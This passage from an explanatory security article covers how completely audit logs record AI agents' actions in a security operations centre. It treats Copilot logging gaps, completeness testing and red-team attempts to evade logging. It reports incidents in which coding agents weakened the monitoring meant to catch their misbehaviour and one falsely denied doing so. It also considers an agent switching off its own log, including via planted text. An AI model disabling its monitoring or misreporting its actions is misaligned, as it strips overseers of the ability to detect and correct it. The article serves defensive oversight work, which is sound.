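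In the Lisbon investigation, a lapsed subscription would look the same as a day with no activity. An analyst could search the SIEM for everything Copilot did under the employee's account, get no results and close the case.

Microsoft's documentation is more reassuring. It states that an organisation that has enabled auditing needs no further set-up to record Copilot use. Each entry should show who used Copilot and when, and which files, emails or other resources Copilot opened. The entry can also include the model's name and version.

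| What Microsoft documents | What researchers found | What a SOC should check |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing records Copilot's use without further set-up | Entries can fail to reach the SIEM (Graslie) | Whether a known action appears in the SIEM as well as in Microsoft's portal |
| Entries refer to the files that Copilot opened | Some entries were missing until August 2025 (Pistachio) | Whether older investigations relied on an empty log |
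| The log records changes to Copilot Studio agents by default | Four kinds of change were missing, and two became unreliable again after a fix (Datadog Security Labs) | Each kind of change, again after every update |

The claims in the first row are compatible, because Microsoft describes the entries its own service creates, while Graslie describes what happens to them on the way to a company's tools. An analyst who finds no entry in the SIEM should therefore also search Microsoft's portal before the retention period ends.

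According to Microsoft's documentation, auditing does not automatically cover AI applications from other companies. A customer has to turn on these records and pay based on how many there are, and Microsoft then keeps them for 180 days. A manager who knows only that auditing is on could wrongly assume that the log covers every AI tool the staff use.

All these cases concern Microsoft, but they don't show that its logs are worse than its competitors'. Datadog could identify missing entries because Microsoft had published a list of the entries to expect, and missing entries are harder to identify when a vendor publishes no such list.

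### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's control

The gaps in Microsoft's logs came from product faults, but an agent with enough permissions can also reduce the monitoring of its own actions. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two internal incidents in which its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour, and that one of the agents falsely denied it.

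A monitored system should not control its own logging. Copilot Studio broke this rule by letting anyone who could edit an agent also switch off its conversation log. For the SOC's login agent, the system that locks accounts should record every lock, and the SIEM should record every search. The agent's credentials should not allow it to stop, edit or redirect those records. Alerts about changes to the logging settings should go to people who do not run the agent.

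Separate records contain less context than the agent's own log. The account system may show that the agent's account locked USER_7d41c9 at 10:16, but not which alert the agent was working on or who had instructed it, so the SOC still needs the agent's log. If every request carries an ID that both systems store, investigators can match the two records and notice when one is missing.

A customer that buys a hosted product has less choice about where actions are logged. Microsoft, for example, runs Copilot, stores the files it reads, and also writes the audit log, so the customer can't move the logging to another system. The customer can still test whether the records are complete and keep its own copies in case the originals are later lost.

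US government guidance now covers the same problem in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The fourth is to validate and secure the monitors that watch an agent, and the fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. To prepare for incidents, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Leaving a logging setting where an agent can reach it is one such mistake.

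*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent. Following that advice would require a change at the leading AI companies. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that these companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring during tests because people can't read so much data. A SOC also has too much data for people to read, but it can find missing records without a model by using ordinary software to compare two lists of ID numbers.

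The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, which could include a SOC. In its announcement, NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices.

The guidance's definition of a "control incident" fits a SOC poorly. The agencies use the term for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls. An agent that switched off its own log without being told to would meet this definition. If it did so because of planted text, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The SOC would lose the same records either way, and without them it might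 be unable to tell which had happened. Its procedures should therefore cover both cases.

### Measuring how complete a log is

A SOC can measure gaps in its audit logs by performing known actions and checking for their entries, as Datadog did. Staff first list everything the agent can do, including changes to its settings, and describe the entry each action should produce. They then run each action from a test account and record the exact time. They use files and alerts created for the test, which also keeps employees' personal data out of it.

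They should wait before they count, because entries can arrive late. Datadog allowed 24 hours. The staff then search for each entry in the place where an investigator would look, which is usually the SIEM, and compare the results with records that the agent does not write:

- **File records** from the storage system show which documents the agent's account opened or changed.
- **Network records** from a gateway show which outside services the agent contacted, and when.
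- **Identity records** from the login system show when the agent signed in and when someone changed an account or a permission.

These records help explain each missing entry. If the login system shows that the agent never locked the test account, the test action failed and there was nothing to record. If the agent did lock the account and the entry is in the vendor's portal but not in the SIEM, the entry was lost on the way to the SIEM, as in Graslie's examples. If the entry is in neither, the product probably never wrote it, and only the vendor can fix that.

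Suppose a SOC runs 200 test actions, confirms that all of them took place and finds entries for 194. The log is then 194 / 200 = 97% complete for this test. If the 200 actions were a random sample of the agent's ordinary work, the true share of missing entries could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If each action had an independent 3% chance of leaving no entry, an investigation that depended on ten actions would lack at least one of them with a probability of

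1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about one time in four. A figure of 97% therefore sounds better than it is.

Gaps are also unlikely to be spread evenly. In Copilot Studio, whether a change was logged depended on its type. The invented figures below add up to the same 194 out of 200.

| Kind of action | Test actions | Entries found | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Read a file or an email | 60 | 60 | 100% |
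| Close an alert | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Lock an account | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Change the agent's settings | 8 | 2 | 25% |

This log would be adequate for finding out why the agent closed an alert, but nearly useless for identifying who had changed the agent's permissions. The SOC should report results separately for each kind of action and test rare but dangerous actions more often than they occur in daily work. The six missing entries prove that there is a fault, but eight attempts are too few to estimate a rate.

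Staff should count the test actions that have an entry rather than the total number of entries. An agent that repeats a search after an error may write two entries for one action, so a log with 200 entries could be missing several of the 200 test actions. Even if all 200 have an entry, up to about 1.5% of ordinary actions could still go unrecorded.

The full test is worth repeating after each update to the agent or the logging service, since two of Datadog's four entries failed again within weeks of passing. To catch silent failures between tests, software can perform one harmless action every hour and raise an alert if its log entry does not arrive within the usual delay. This would detect a lapsed subscription within a day or so, at almost no cost.

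A SOC can also check the audit log against other records of the agent's real work, which covers actions that nobody thought to test. Each month, software could list every file that the storage system recorded the agent's account opening and look for matching entries in the audit log. This comparison misses any event that is absent from both records. It would not have worked for Microsoft 365 Copilot using only Microsoft's own log, because a file that Copilot opened produced no ordinary file-access entry to compare.

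### Deliberate evasion

Finding log entries for 194 of 200 test actions does not reliably show how well the log would capture someone trying to stay out of it. The SOC chose the test actions, whereas an evader looks for an action that leaves no entry and repeats it. For example, a company that gave Copilot 200 ordinary requests in early July 2025 might have found nearly all the entries and judged the log sound, even though a user who knew about the logging flaw could have read file after file without leaving a record.

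Testing whether audit logging can be evaded requires people who try to evade it. The SOC could place a marked file in the test system and ask a red team to get the agent to read it without leaving a log entry, using as many attempts and methods as they like. A list of the methods that worked is more useful than a success rate, which would depend on how many poor ideas the team had tried first. Even if the team finds no method, a more skilled or patient attacker might.

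Investigators who have reason to suspect evasion should therefore treat a missing entry as inconclusive. In the Lisbon case, an accurate report would state that the audit log contains no record of Copilot opening the contracts, and then list the other records investigators checked. If those records can't rule out that the intruder read the contracts, the company should consider warning the customers.
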